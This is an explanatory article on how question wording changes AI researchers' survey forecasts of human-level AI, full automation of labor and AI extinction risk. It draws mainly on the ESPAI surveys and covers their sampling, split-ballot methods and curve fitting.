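# How Question Wording Changes AI Researchers' Answers About Risk and Timelines

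## What the surveys ask and how a wording effect is detected

Surveys of AI researchers are a common source of estimates of when machines will match human abilities and how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. The answers depend partly on how the surveyor asks. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), some researchers estimated how many years it would take before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability that machines would be able to do this by certain fixed dates, and their combined answer put the 50% point 34 years away. Software assigned researchers to the two versions at random, so differences in expertise or temperament are unlikely to explain the gap, which leaves the form of the question. A wording effect is a difference in answers between otherwise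 comparable people that is caused by how the question is asked.

AI policy rests on guesses about when powerful systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists sensitivity to wording as a weakness of the expert surveys behind these guesses. A 2025 call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, makes expert agreement on its safety a condition for lifting the ban. The wording of a survey question could therefore affect whether that condition is met.

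### The survey series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, its largest edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey's methods in detail, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results.

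The organizers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. The 2,778 people who replied make up 15% of the working addresses. The organizers offered each of them $50 or an equivalent reward. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views on AI risk. The 2022 edition went only to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML.

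Much of the ESPAI questionnaire is about timing. Each respondent estimates when AI could do four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Respondents also estimate when AI could do everything, which ESPAI defines in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents also judge how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, how much concern misinformation and similar problems deserve, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Severe disempowerment here means a permanent loss of humanity's power that is as bad as extinction.

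No respondent sees all of this. To keep the survey short (about 16 minutes), the software shows most questions to only a random fraction of people, and where a question has several versions, each person gets one. In 2023, only 655 people answered the extinction question that set a limit of 100 years because nearly all of the roughly two thousand others had received one of two other versions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains. Some readers have wrongly assumed that the others declined to answer.

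### Splitting the sample

The standard way to detect a wording effect is a split-ballot experiment. The surveyor writes two versions of a question, randomly assigns one to each respondent, and compares the answers. Suppose 100 researchers receive each version, and 48 of those given version A put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, compared with 38 of those given version B. Because the groups were formed at random, they should have a similar mix of optimists and pessimists, and should roughly match even on traits nobody thought to measure.

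Chance alone can produce a gap between the two groups. If the wording made no difference, the same 86 people would have said 10% or more whichever version they got. Randomly splitting those 86 and the other 114 into two groups of 100 would produce a difference of ten or more people about one time in five. A ten-point gap between groups of this size is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect. With 1,000 people per version and the same percentages (480 against 380), chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 splits.

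The number of people who answer each version limits how small a wording effect an edition of ESPAI can detect. In 2022, 149 people answered the basic extinction question and 162 answered a version about losing control of AI systems. If about half of each group would give 10% or more, the gap from chance alone would be within about 11 percentage points 19 times out of 20, so a real wording effect of five or six points could easily go unnoticed. In 2023, the same two versions had 1,321 and 661 answers, which reduces the margin to about 5 points.

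A split ballot can also show no wording effect. One ESPAI question asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gives a few examples of such research. In 2023, half of the respondents who got this question saw one more example, about bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues found that the addition did not affect the answers, and pooled the two versions.

What about the 85% who never replied? For the level of an estimate they matter. The ESPAI team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found people working in industry only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For the gap between two versions they matter much less, because the random assignment comes after people have decided to take part. Whatever is unusual about the people who take part is equally unusual on both sides of the split. (They may still be more or less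 sensitive to wording than their absent colleagues, and a split ballot among respondents cannot rule that out.)

Losing people after the assignment threatens the comparison more directly if one version annoys or confuses more of them than the other. Few people seem to have quit out of annoyance in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished the survey and, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Confusion is harder to rule out, because the analysts discarded roughly 1,350 of 17,793 timing answers, nearly 8%, for being incomplete, lacking a usable number or being logically impossible. If those answers came mostly from one version, the remaining groups would no longer be quite comparable.

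### Medians, means and cumulative probability

Analysts reduce each group's answers to a single number, and the choice of number can enlarge or hide a wording effect. If seven researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 80%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by seven, is about 16%, higher than six of the seven answers. The real data have much the same shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused ESPAI's basic extinction question, cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023.

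The mean is sensitive to a few very worried people. If the 80 were 99, the mean would rise to almost 19%, while the median would stay the same. For wording effects, however, the median is more misleading, because people favor round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. If a new wording moves only the middle researcher from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, although the mean rises by less than one point. A report that one version "doubled the risk estimate" can therefore describe a large shift in opinion or a very small one, and readers need the full spread of answers to tell which.

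For dates, the mean is useless as a summary because some respondents wrote that a milestone would never arrive, and the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years. Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists a mean of about 784,000 years until FAOL is 50% likely and a median of 70 years.

Such date estimates are cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that an event has happened by a given year. Someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. The 50% includes the earlier 10%, so the second decade adds 40 points, and the total cannot fall as the years pass. In 2023, however, 206 people gave probabilities that fell over time. Some of them also gave sets of three probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, apparently treating each as the chance for a separate period. The analysts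 removed these answers.

Each respondent supplies three points on such a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves year by year, and found the year the average reached 50%. For HLMI that year was 2047, the survey's most familiar result. The date comes from the averaging rather than from an answer that a typical researcher wrote down.

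A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that can, and the combined forecast barely changed. Using the median of the curves instead of their average had a larger effect. The disagreement among respondents is larger still. With the HLMI and FAOL answers pooled, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski points out that wording causes part of this spread, because the pool mixes people who answered different versions of the question.

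### Same event, different event, different people

A split ballot can show that the version of the question caused a gap in the answers, but not that anyone was inconsistent, because that depends on what the versions mean.

A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a wording effect between two questions that ask for the same thing and so should get matching answers. The two timing versions qualify. A fixed-years question names a future year and asks how probable it is that the event will have happened by then. A fixed-probabilities question names a probability, such as 50%, and asks by when the event will be that likely to have happened. Both ask for points on a single cumulative curve, and a researcher who answers "20 years" when the survey supplies the 50% ought to answer "50%" when it supplies the 20 years. If large random groups nevertheless produce clearly different curves, then some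 of these people would have contradicted themselves had they faced both versions. (Nobody did face both. ESPAI keeps each person on one version throughout, to limit confusion, so the contradiction shows up only between groups.)

Other pairs of wordings describe different events, so the answers may reasonably differ. For example, the 100-year limit in one version of the extinction question excludes later catastrophes, so a researcher can consistently answer 8% with the limit and 10% without it. The answers would break the rules of probability only if the one with the limit were higher.

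Researchers differ on whether to treat the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts as a wording effect. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Adamczewski considers it legitimate to treat the two as framings of one question, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues are more guarded. They would call the gap a framing effect insofar as both definitions describe the same event, but they allow that respondents may see less of a connection between the two. They also note that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Random assignment compares the two versions with all these differences included, so it cannot show which difference caused the gap.

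Comparisons between separate surveys are even weaker evidence, because the respondents differ as well as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of ESPAI's extinction question to survey the audience of a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The paper lists four likely contributors to this roughly tenfold gap: the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question had gained a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The data don't show how much each contributed.

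Surveys of similar people can produce different answers even when the wording is similar. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. ESPAI's median for an outcome described in the same way was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys with different wordings could therefore have causes other than the wording.

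Comparisons between ESPAI editions need the same caution. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording was unchanged, but the survey expanded from inviting researchers who had published at two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to inviting those from six. To check whether this caused the shift, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider pool is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift.

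## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI. Within the 2023 edition, the form of the question made a difference of 17 years. The date was 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 for the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

The 13-year shift is still real. Both editions used both forms, and the move toward earlier dates remained when Grace and colleagues compared only the fixed-probabilities answers. Chance alone would produce a shift that large about one time in 10,000. Even the fixed-years group's 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave with both forms combined. The surveys therefore measure changes in opinion more reliably than the opinion itself.

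### One curve, two sets of questions

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2019, using both forms. Fixed-probabilities respondents were asked "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?", then the same for 50% and 90%. Fixed-years respondents were asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?", then the same for 20 and 50 years. ESPAI uses the same three probabilities and usually the same three years. The years in the 2016 edition are less certain, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists 10, 25 and 50, while Zhang and colleagues report 10, 20 and 40 for the HLMI question.

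Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 years and 90% within 70. These are three points on her cumulative curve. If she had received the fixed-years form instead, she should have answered 10% for 10 years, between 10% and 50% for 20 years, and between 50% and 90% for 50 years. The two forms sample different points on the curve, but neither gives her a reason to change it.

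The gamma distribution that fills in the rest of the curve is a standard formula for waiting times. Its two adjustable numbers are a shape, which governs how slowly the curve gets going, and a scale, which stretches it along the time axis. Software searches for the pair that makes the squared misses at the three points add up to the least. For this respondent, a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 years come very close. The chance of HLMI within t years is then

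1 − (1 + t/18) × e^(−t/18)

This is the waiting time for two random steps in a row, each taking 18 years on average. The formula gives 11% at 10 years, 50% at 30 and 90% at 70, almost exactly what she wrote. It also gives about 30% at 20 years and 77% at 50, which she never wrote. If she had given those values on the fixed-years form, the software would have recovered nearly the same curve, with the 50% point still 30 years away.

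When the analysts average everyone's curves, they average probabilities rather than dates, so the combined answer needn't fall halfway between 17 and 34. Suppose, for illustration, that each group's average curve is also a gamma curve with a shape of 2, and that the two curves reach 50% at the reported 17 and 34 years:

| Years after the survey | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group | Average |
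|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 50% | 21% | 35% |
| 24 | 68% | 33% | 51% |
| 34 | 85% | 50% | 67% |

The average passes 50% just before year 24, which is 2047 counting from 2023. The real curves are less regular than these, but the arithmetic is the same. One group thinks HLMI is about twice as likely to have arrived by the published date as the other group does.

### The same question in other years

The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues estimated the size of the 2016 effect with a regression that controlled for gender, seniority, citations and the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form gave 50% dates about 29% sooner. The evidence for that figure is modest (p = 0.044, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100). The difference between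 regions was much larger, with researchers who had studied in North America giving dates nearly three times as far away as those who had studied in Asia.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar regression on 289 researchers in 2019 and found a larger effect. They report that the fixed-probabilities form made timelines 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, which means a reduction of about 43%. They also warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. Their definition of HLMI only required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on ESPAI's stricter requirement that machines do *every* task better and more cheaply.

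The figures for 2016 (29%) and 2019 (43%) come from regressions on individual answers, while the 2023 figure (50%) compares two group curves, so the rise across the three isn't good evidence that the effect is growing.

The 2019 survey also included people who had taken part in 2016. The team wrote to all 352 of them, and 49 gave answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. Each of the 49 received the original HLMI definition and the same form as before. The medians were as follows:

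| Form | Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until 10% | 17 | 20 |
| | Years until 50% | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until 90% | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Over three years, the median probabilities in the fixed-years group fell by half or more, and a test of the change gave p = 0.03. In the fixed-probabilities group, the dates moved in both directions, and the same test gave p = 0.86. With only the fixed-years form, the survey would have supported the conclusion that researchers had become more skeptical. With only the fixed-probabilities form, it would have supported the conclusion that their views had not changed.

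The contrast is weaker than the two p-values suggest. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't establish that the groups differ, especially when each has fewer than 30 people. Establishing that requires comparing the two changes directly. For all 49 people together, the 50% date went from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant.

The levels in the table are more striking than the changes. In 2019, researchers asked when the event would reach a 50% chance of having happened gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of the same event within 40 years gave a median answer of 10%, a fifth of the 50% implied by the first group's answer.

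### A survey in which the 50% dates agreed

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms to ask about the first AI system with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers, from the same six publication venues as the 2023 ESPAI, and 825 US adults. The fixed-years version asked for the probability of such a system existing in each of 2024, 2034 and 2100. The fixed-probabilities version asked for the years in which the probability would be 10%, 50% and 90%.

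This time the two forms agreed on the 50% date, around 2050 for the researchers. A test on the researchers and the public together found no significant difference (p = 0.88). The curves still differed in slope. On average, researchers gave a 36% chance by 2034 under fixed years, compared with 26% under fixed probabilities. By 2100 the order had reversed, with 66% under fixed years and 77% under fixed probabilities. The fixed-years form therefore produced higher estimates for the next decade, the opposite of the pattern for HLMI.

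After giving their own forecasts, respondents guessed what the median AI researcher would answer to the middle question of the same form. When the question fixed the year at 2034 and asked for a probability, the median guess was 50%, but the actual median was 25%. When it fixed the probability at 50% and asked for a year, the median guess was 2050, which matched the actual median. The 50% date that researchers attributed to their colleagues was therefore 16 years earlier under the fixed-years form. Dreksler and colleagues say it's unclear whether the form of the question or something about this topic is responsible. One possibility is that people who have no idea what others think write 50%, which would skew the results only when the question supplies the year and asks for a probability.

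### Why the two forms might produce different answers

Most respondents probably don't have a probability curve in mind before they see the question. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. The others presumably worked out an answer on the spot, so the details of the question could affect what they said. The 2017 paper on the first ESPAI cites two earlier forecasting studies in which the two forms of question produced different answers, but it doesn't draw an explanation from them. Three possible explanations can be checked against the survey data.

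A number in a question can pull answers toward itself, an effect called anchoring. A list of 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest to an unsure respondent that the event is decades away, whereas the fixed-probabilities form suggests no years. The cleanest test would give different lists of years to random groups. Zhang and colleagues did something a little like this by accident in 2019, when they asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. Their fixed-years questions offered 1, 5 and 10 years, while the 2016 questions on milestones had offered 10, 20 and 50. Among newly recruited respondents, with both forms combined, forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier than in 2016. The date for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Among returning respondents with the fixed-probabilities form, who saw no list of years in either survey, milestone forecasts moved later (p = 0.04).

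Anchoring would produce that pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The comparison is between new and returning respondents, and language models improved a great deal between the surveys. The 2019 questions also asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, rather than when it would be feasible, which could by itself explain why the returning respondents gave later dates. The survey on subjective experience counts against the simplest version of anchoring. Its list of years ran to 2100, 76 years ahead, so distant years should have pulled the fixed-years answers even later than in ESPAI, but the 50% dates matched.

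**Reluctance to give extreme probabilities.** If people avoid numbers near 0% and 100%, the fixed-years form should produce a curve that is too high in the early years and too low in the late ones. The fixed-probabilities form would be less affected, because it supplies the 10% and the 90%. The researchers' answers about subjective experience fit this pattern well, but the answers from people who took both the 2016 and 2019 surveys don't. In 2019, their median probabilities under fixed years were 1%, 4% and 10%, so they were willing to give very small numbers, and they stayed far below the middle of the scale even at 40 years.

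A fixed-probabilities respondent gives a 50% date directly. If a fixed-years respondent never gives a probability as high as 50%, the software has to extrapolate the date from a curve fitted to their answers. Suppose someone's answers were the 2016 medians in the table above, 2%, 10% and 22% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve near those points reaches 50% after roughly 80 years, twice as far away as the last year in the question. The respondent may well have no opinion about that period, or may think that HLMI will probably never arrive. A gamma curve can't represent the second view because it always approaches 100% eventually.

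Curve fitting can enlarge the gap in published dates, but it can't have created it, because the 10% and the 50% at 40 years are raw medians that don't depend on a curve. Adamczewski's refit of the 2023 data with more flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast, which also suggests that the choice of curve matters little. Dreksler and colleagues, however, replaced the gamma distribution with a series of more flexible curves, which they tried on each respondent's answers. No curve passed their checks for about 9% of respondents, whom they left out of the comparison between forms.

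A fourth explanation seems to fit the HLMI data better than any of these. The fixed-probabilities form requires everyone to name a year for 50% and another for 90%, even people who doubt that the event will ever be that likely. On the fixed-years form, those people can give low probabilities, such as 1%, 4% and 10%. Dreksler and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own survey, where the fixed-probabilities form had no "never" option, and they warn that this may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. Asked separately, the researchers they surveyed gave an average chance of 29% that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. Someone who believes that cannot consistently name a year for 90%. ESPAI respondents could write "never", but asking them for a number of years hardly encouraged that answer.

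This would explain why the fixed-years answers are lower for distant years, for both HLMI and subjective experience. It doesn't explain why they were higher in the near term for subjective experience. Perhaps the opening question about 2024 led people to start from a small positive number and work upward, but that is a guess. An experiment could test the role of doubt by adding a visible "never" box to the fixed-probabilities form for a random half of respondents. If the fourth explanation is right, the 50% dates from respondents shown the box should move toward those of the fixed-years group.

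### Which form has been more accurate?

Psychologists who study forecasting generally use the fixed-years form, while surveys about HLMI before 2016 tended to use fixed probabilities. When Grace and colleagues consulted the forecasting literature for the first ESPAI, they found no clear guidance on which form leads to more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues still listed the question for future research.

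HLMI forecasts can't show which form is more accurate until HLMI arrives, or until enough time has passed without it. Forecasts of narrower milestones can be scored sooner. Zhang and colleagues counted how many milestones had been reached by January 1, 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 of the milestones on the list would have been reached by then, and two had been. The 2019 forecasts implied about 1.7, and one had been. Chance could explain both differences. The forecasts also combine answers to both forms of the question, so the results don't show directly which form did better. But fewer milestones had been reached than the forecasts implied, so the fixed-years form, which gives later dates, would probably have done slightly better.

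The 2016 forecasts look too cautious when judged only by the two milestones that had been reached, although they look a little too bold across the whole list. An AI system beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, while the 2016 respondents had put the 50% date in late 2033. Another beat top players at poker in July 2019, about two years before the respondents' 50% date. Milestones that arrive early can be scored first, so a score based only on milestones already reached will favor whichever form of the question gives earlier dates.

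The same problem affects the task labeled "Millennium Prize", one of 39 in the 2023 ESPAI. The label refers to the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and Grace and colleagues describe the task as solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which was still in the future, so the 50% date was later than 2043. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, came in November 2026, three years after the survey. ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, so the milestone may have arrived even sooner.

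The combined forecast for this task was much too late, and the fixed-years form probably missed by more, since its answers were systematically later. But one early arrival is only weak evidence in favor of fixed probabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the fixed-probabilities group had given the task a 6% chance within three years and the fixed-years group 3%. The proof would then favor the first group by only two to one. It would take about seven independent arrivals of this kind to bring the odds above a hundred to one. Other mathematical milestones can't simply be added to the count, because the same advances in AI may bring several of them within reach at once.

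A fair comparison would score every milestone, including those that haven't arrived, separately for each form of the question. This is feasible because the anonymized answers from the 2023 survey are public. Scoring whole curves would be better than scoring single dates. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a forecaster who gives an event a high chance by July 7 gets a poor score if it happens on July 14, even though the forecast was nearly right. Scoring the whole curve would also count the probability the forecaster gave for July 14.

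Even a thorough comparison might not show which form of the question draws out better judgment. If AI advances faster than most researchers expect, any form that leads people to name earlier dates will score well, whether or not it helps them think. In a slow period the same form would score badly, as it might have on the count up to 2022. To show better judgment, researchers given one form would have to distinguish the milestones that come soon from those that come late more accurately than researchers given the other.

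It is also uncertain whether a question form that works well for milestones will work well for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues tested in two ways whether new respondents in 2019 who expected the milestones early also tended to expect HLMI early, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.70 and p = 0.79). A question form could therefore be the better choice for asking about laundry or theorems but the worse one for asking when machines will be able to do everything.

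## Automating every task or every occupation

In 2023, asking about every occupation (FAOL) instead of every task (HLMI) changed the date for a 50% chance by 69 years, four times as much as the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities did. Different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts' web page of results, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, lists 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

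### The definitions and the dates

The two definitions share most of their wording, but a few phrases differ, and so does some of the material around them:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | "every task" | "any occupation" |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| State of the machines | They "can accomplish" the tasks | They "could be built" to do the work |
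| What to ignore | Anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury | The same |
| Feasibility or use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption about science | It continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Questions leading up to it | None about particular jobs | Four occupations, then the last occupation to be automated |
| Years in the fixed-years form | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 50 |

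The 40 in the last row is an error from an earlier edition. The organizers kept it so that the editions would stay comparable. If anything, the phrase "could be built" should make FAOL estimates earlier, because machines that could be built need not exist yet.

The forecasts nevertheless put FAOL much later in all three editions that Grace and colleagues compare:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
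|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(An appendix to the same paper gives 2138 instead of 2136.) The gap in years was smallest in 2023, but only because both dates had moved earlier. Measured from the survey date, FAOL was nearly four times as far away as HLMI in both 2022 and 2023, compared with less than three times in 2016.

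For FAOL, the averaged curve hides a deep split. When Adamczewski looked at the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, many gave FAOL a chance near zero and many others a chance near 100%. Few respondents were close to the average, so 2116 is a poor guide to what any of them believed. But the averaging did not create the gap, because it is just as obvious in the median raw answers:

| Form | Question | HLMI | FAOL |
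|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until 10% | 5 | 40 |
| | Years until 50% | 20 | 70 |
| | Years until 90% | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| | Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

### Why FAOL should not come later

An occupation seems to be a set of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and talks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Yet respondents gave FAOL later dates than HLMI. Noticing that FAOL is narrower can't explain this, because it would have led them to give earlier dates.

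"Every task" includes long, open-ended work such as running a hospital ward for a year. The FAOL definition also treats an occupation as a task, since it requires machines that could "carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. Respondents may well have thought of tasks as short and well defined, and so not counted the parts of a job that involve deciding what to do next, coping with surprises and answering for the result. That reading would not make their answers consistent with the wording they were given.

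The same conflict appears with single occupations. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They expected this to happen about a decade before HLMI for truck drivers and salespeople, and after HLMI for surgeons and AI researchers. The forecasts imply that machines will be able to do every task before they can do a surgeon's job.

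The HLMI forecast also conflicts with the forecast for a single task. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues report a 50% date 27 years away for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, but only 24 years away for HLMI. HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, including this one, so it can't come first. Only about 250 people forecast each task, and chance could explain a difference of three years. But the difference could also mean that people who answer the HLMI question don't take "every" literally.

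### Testing the explanations

The FAOL question did not tell respondents to assume that science continues, so they could allow for wars or economic collapse, which should make their dates later. In the fixed-years answers, respondents on average gave HLMI an 18% chance within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20, compared with 6% and 12% for FAOL. If the two are the same event and disruption explains the whole difference, disruption would have to prevent that event in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise happen within the next decade.

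That would mean expecting a two-in-three chance that science breaks down within ten years, which is hard to believe. The missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The questions about particular jobs are a more plausible explanation. Besides forecasting the four occupations, the FAOL group had to name an existing occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and predict when that would happen. Someone who has just written that machines won't match a good novelist until 2150 cannot consistently give 2060 for FAOL. The HLMI group did not get these questions, so they could answer without thinking of any hard cases.

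Changes between editions fit this explanation. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form, the 50% date moved about 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023 for the last occupation and about 38 years closer for FAOL, but only 12 years closer for HLMI. FAOL forecasts therefore seem to follow forecasts for the hardest job. This could happen whatever the order of the questions, since FAOL can't arrive before the last occupation becomes automatable. The 32-year estimate is also very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 5 to 59). And the question about the last occupation can't be the full explanation, because the dates for surgeons and AI researchers, which respondents gave before reaching that question, were already later than the date for HLMI.

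Based on their tests of the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, which may make automating occupations seem harder. The other answers give this explanation little support. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than they could write a good machine learning paper (19 years) or prove publishable theorems (22 years). Of the four occupations, AI researcher had the latest date, although most of the work happens at a computer. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics. Another 77 were in the sciences, 56 in healthcare and 49 in management.

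Responsibility and licensing explain that list only a little better. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to sign for a decision, and a company may want a person to hold responsible. These needs could explain the answers about healthcare and management, but mathematicians and programmers need no license. Respondents in both groups were also told to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, though they may have disagreed about whether a license counts as one.

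Respondents may also read FAOL as a forecast of what employers will do, despite the instruction to think of feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economic event, and careful readers have taken it for one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the definition excludes. The same review cites research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. If respondents added a delay of that length, it would account for roughly a third to a half of the 69 years.

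Respondents could also be misreading the HLMI question. If they take "every task" to mean "nearly every task", they leave out the last few tasks, which can take a very long time to automate. If machines could do 900 of 1,000 occupations by 2040, and half of the remainder became automatable every 15 years, machines would reach the last occupation around 2140. The arithmetic is the same for tasks. A person who reads "every" loosely and a person who has just been made to think about the last job could therefore agree about the whole course of automation and still give dates a century apart.

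This would explain why the forecast dates for the mathematics problem and the hardest occupations were later than those for HLMI. It would also explain why the job questions matter, since they make it difficult to read "all occupations" loosely. But it is a guess about what respondents had in mind, and the survey had no question about that.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying three features independently: whether the question says "task" or "occupation", whether it includes the assumption about science, and whether questions about particular hard cases come first. Of the eight possible versions, ESPAI has used two, which differ in all three features. With the 2,488 answers from 2023, each version would have about 310, and each feature would split the whole sample into halves of more than 1,200. Researchers could then ask respondents what they had pictured, including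 whether they meant that machines could do the work or that employers would use machines for it.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 edition included this experiment. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues still write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap", and their discussion of it cites no one who has tested the explanations separately.

### Combining the two answers

Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts pools the HLMI and FAOL answers. Because more people answered about HLMI, it resamples the FAOL answers to give both groups equal weight, so each FAOL answer counts a little more than twice. It then takes the median of the individual curves instead of their average. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski advises against quoting 2073 alone and prefers to give the 20% and 80% dates together.

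The main argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is that when both dates are published, readers mostly hear the earlier one, which is HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Pooling also requires strong assumptions. The pooled date describes a single event only if HLMI and FAOL are logically the same event and respondents understood them that way. If half of the FAOL group was forecasting adoption, the pool mixes forecasts of different events. It certainly mixes forecasts made under different conditions, because only the HLMI forecasts are conditional on undisrupted science. The equal weights also depend on how many wordings the surveyors happened to write. A third version about skills, with its own typical date, would have moved the combined date even if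 nobody had changed their mind.

Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined or unstable, but replies that ESPAI already combines answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so a purist would have to reject the published dates too. This is a fair point about consistency. However, the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions are clearly about the same probability curve, while it is disputed whether the HLMI and FAOL questions are.

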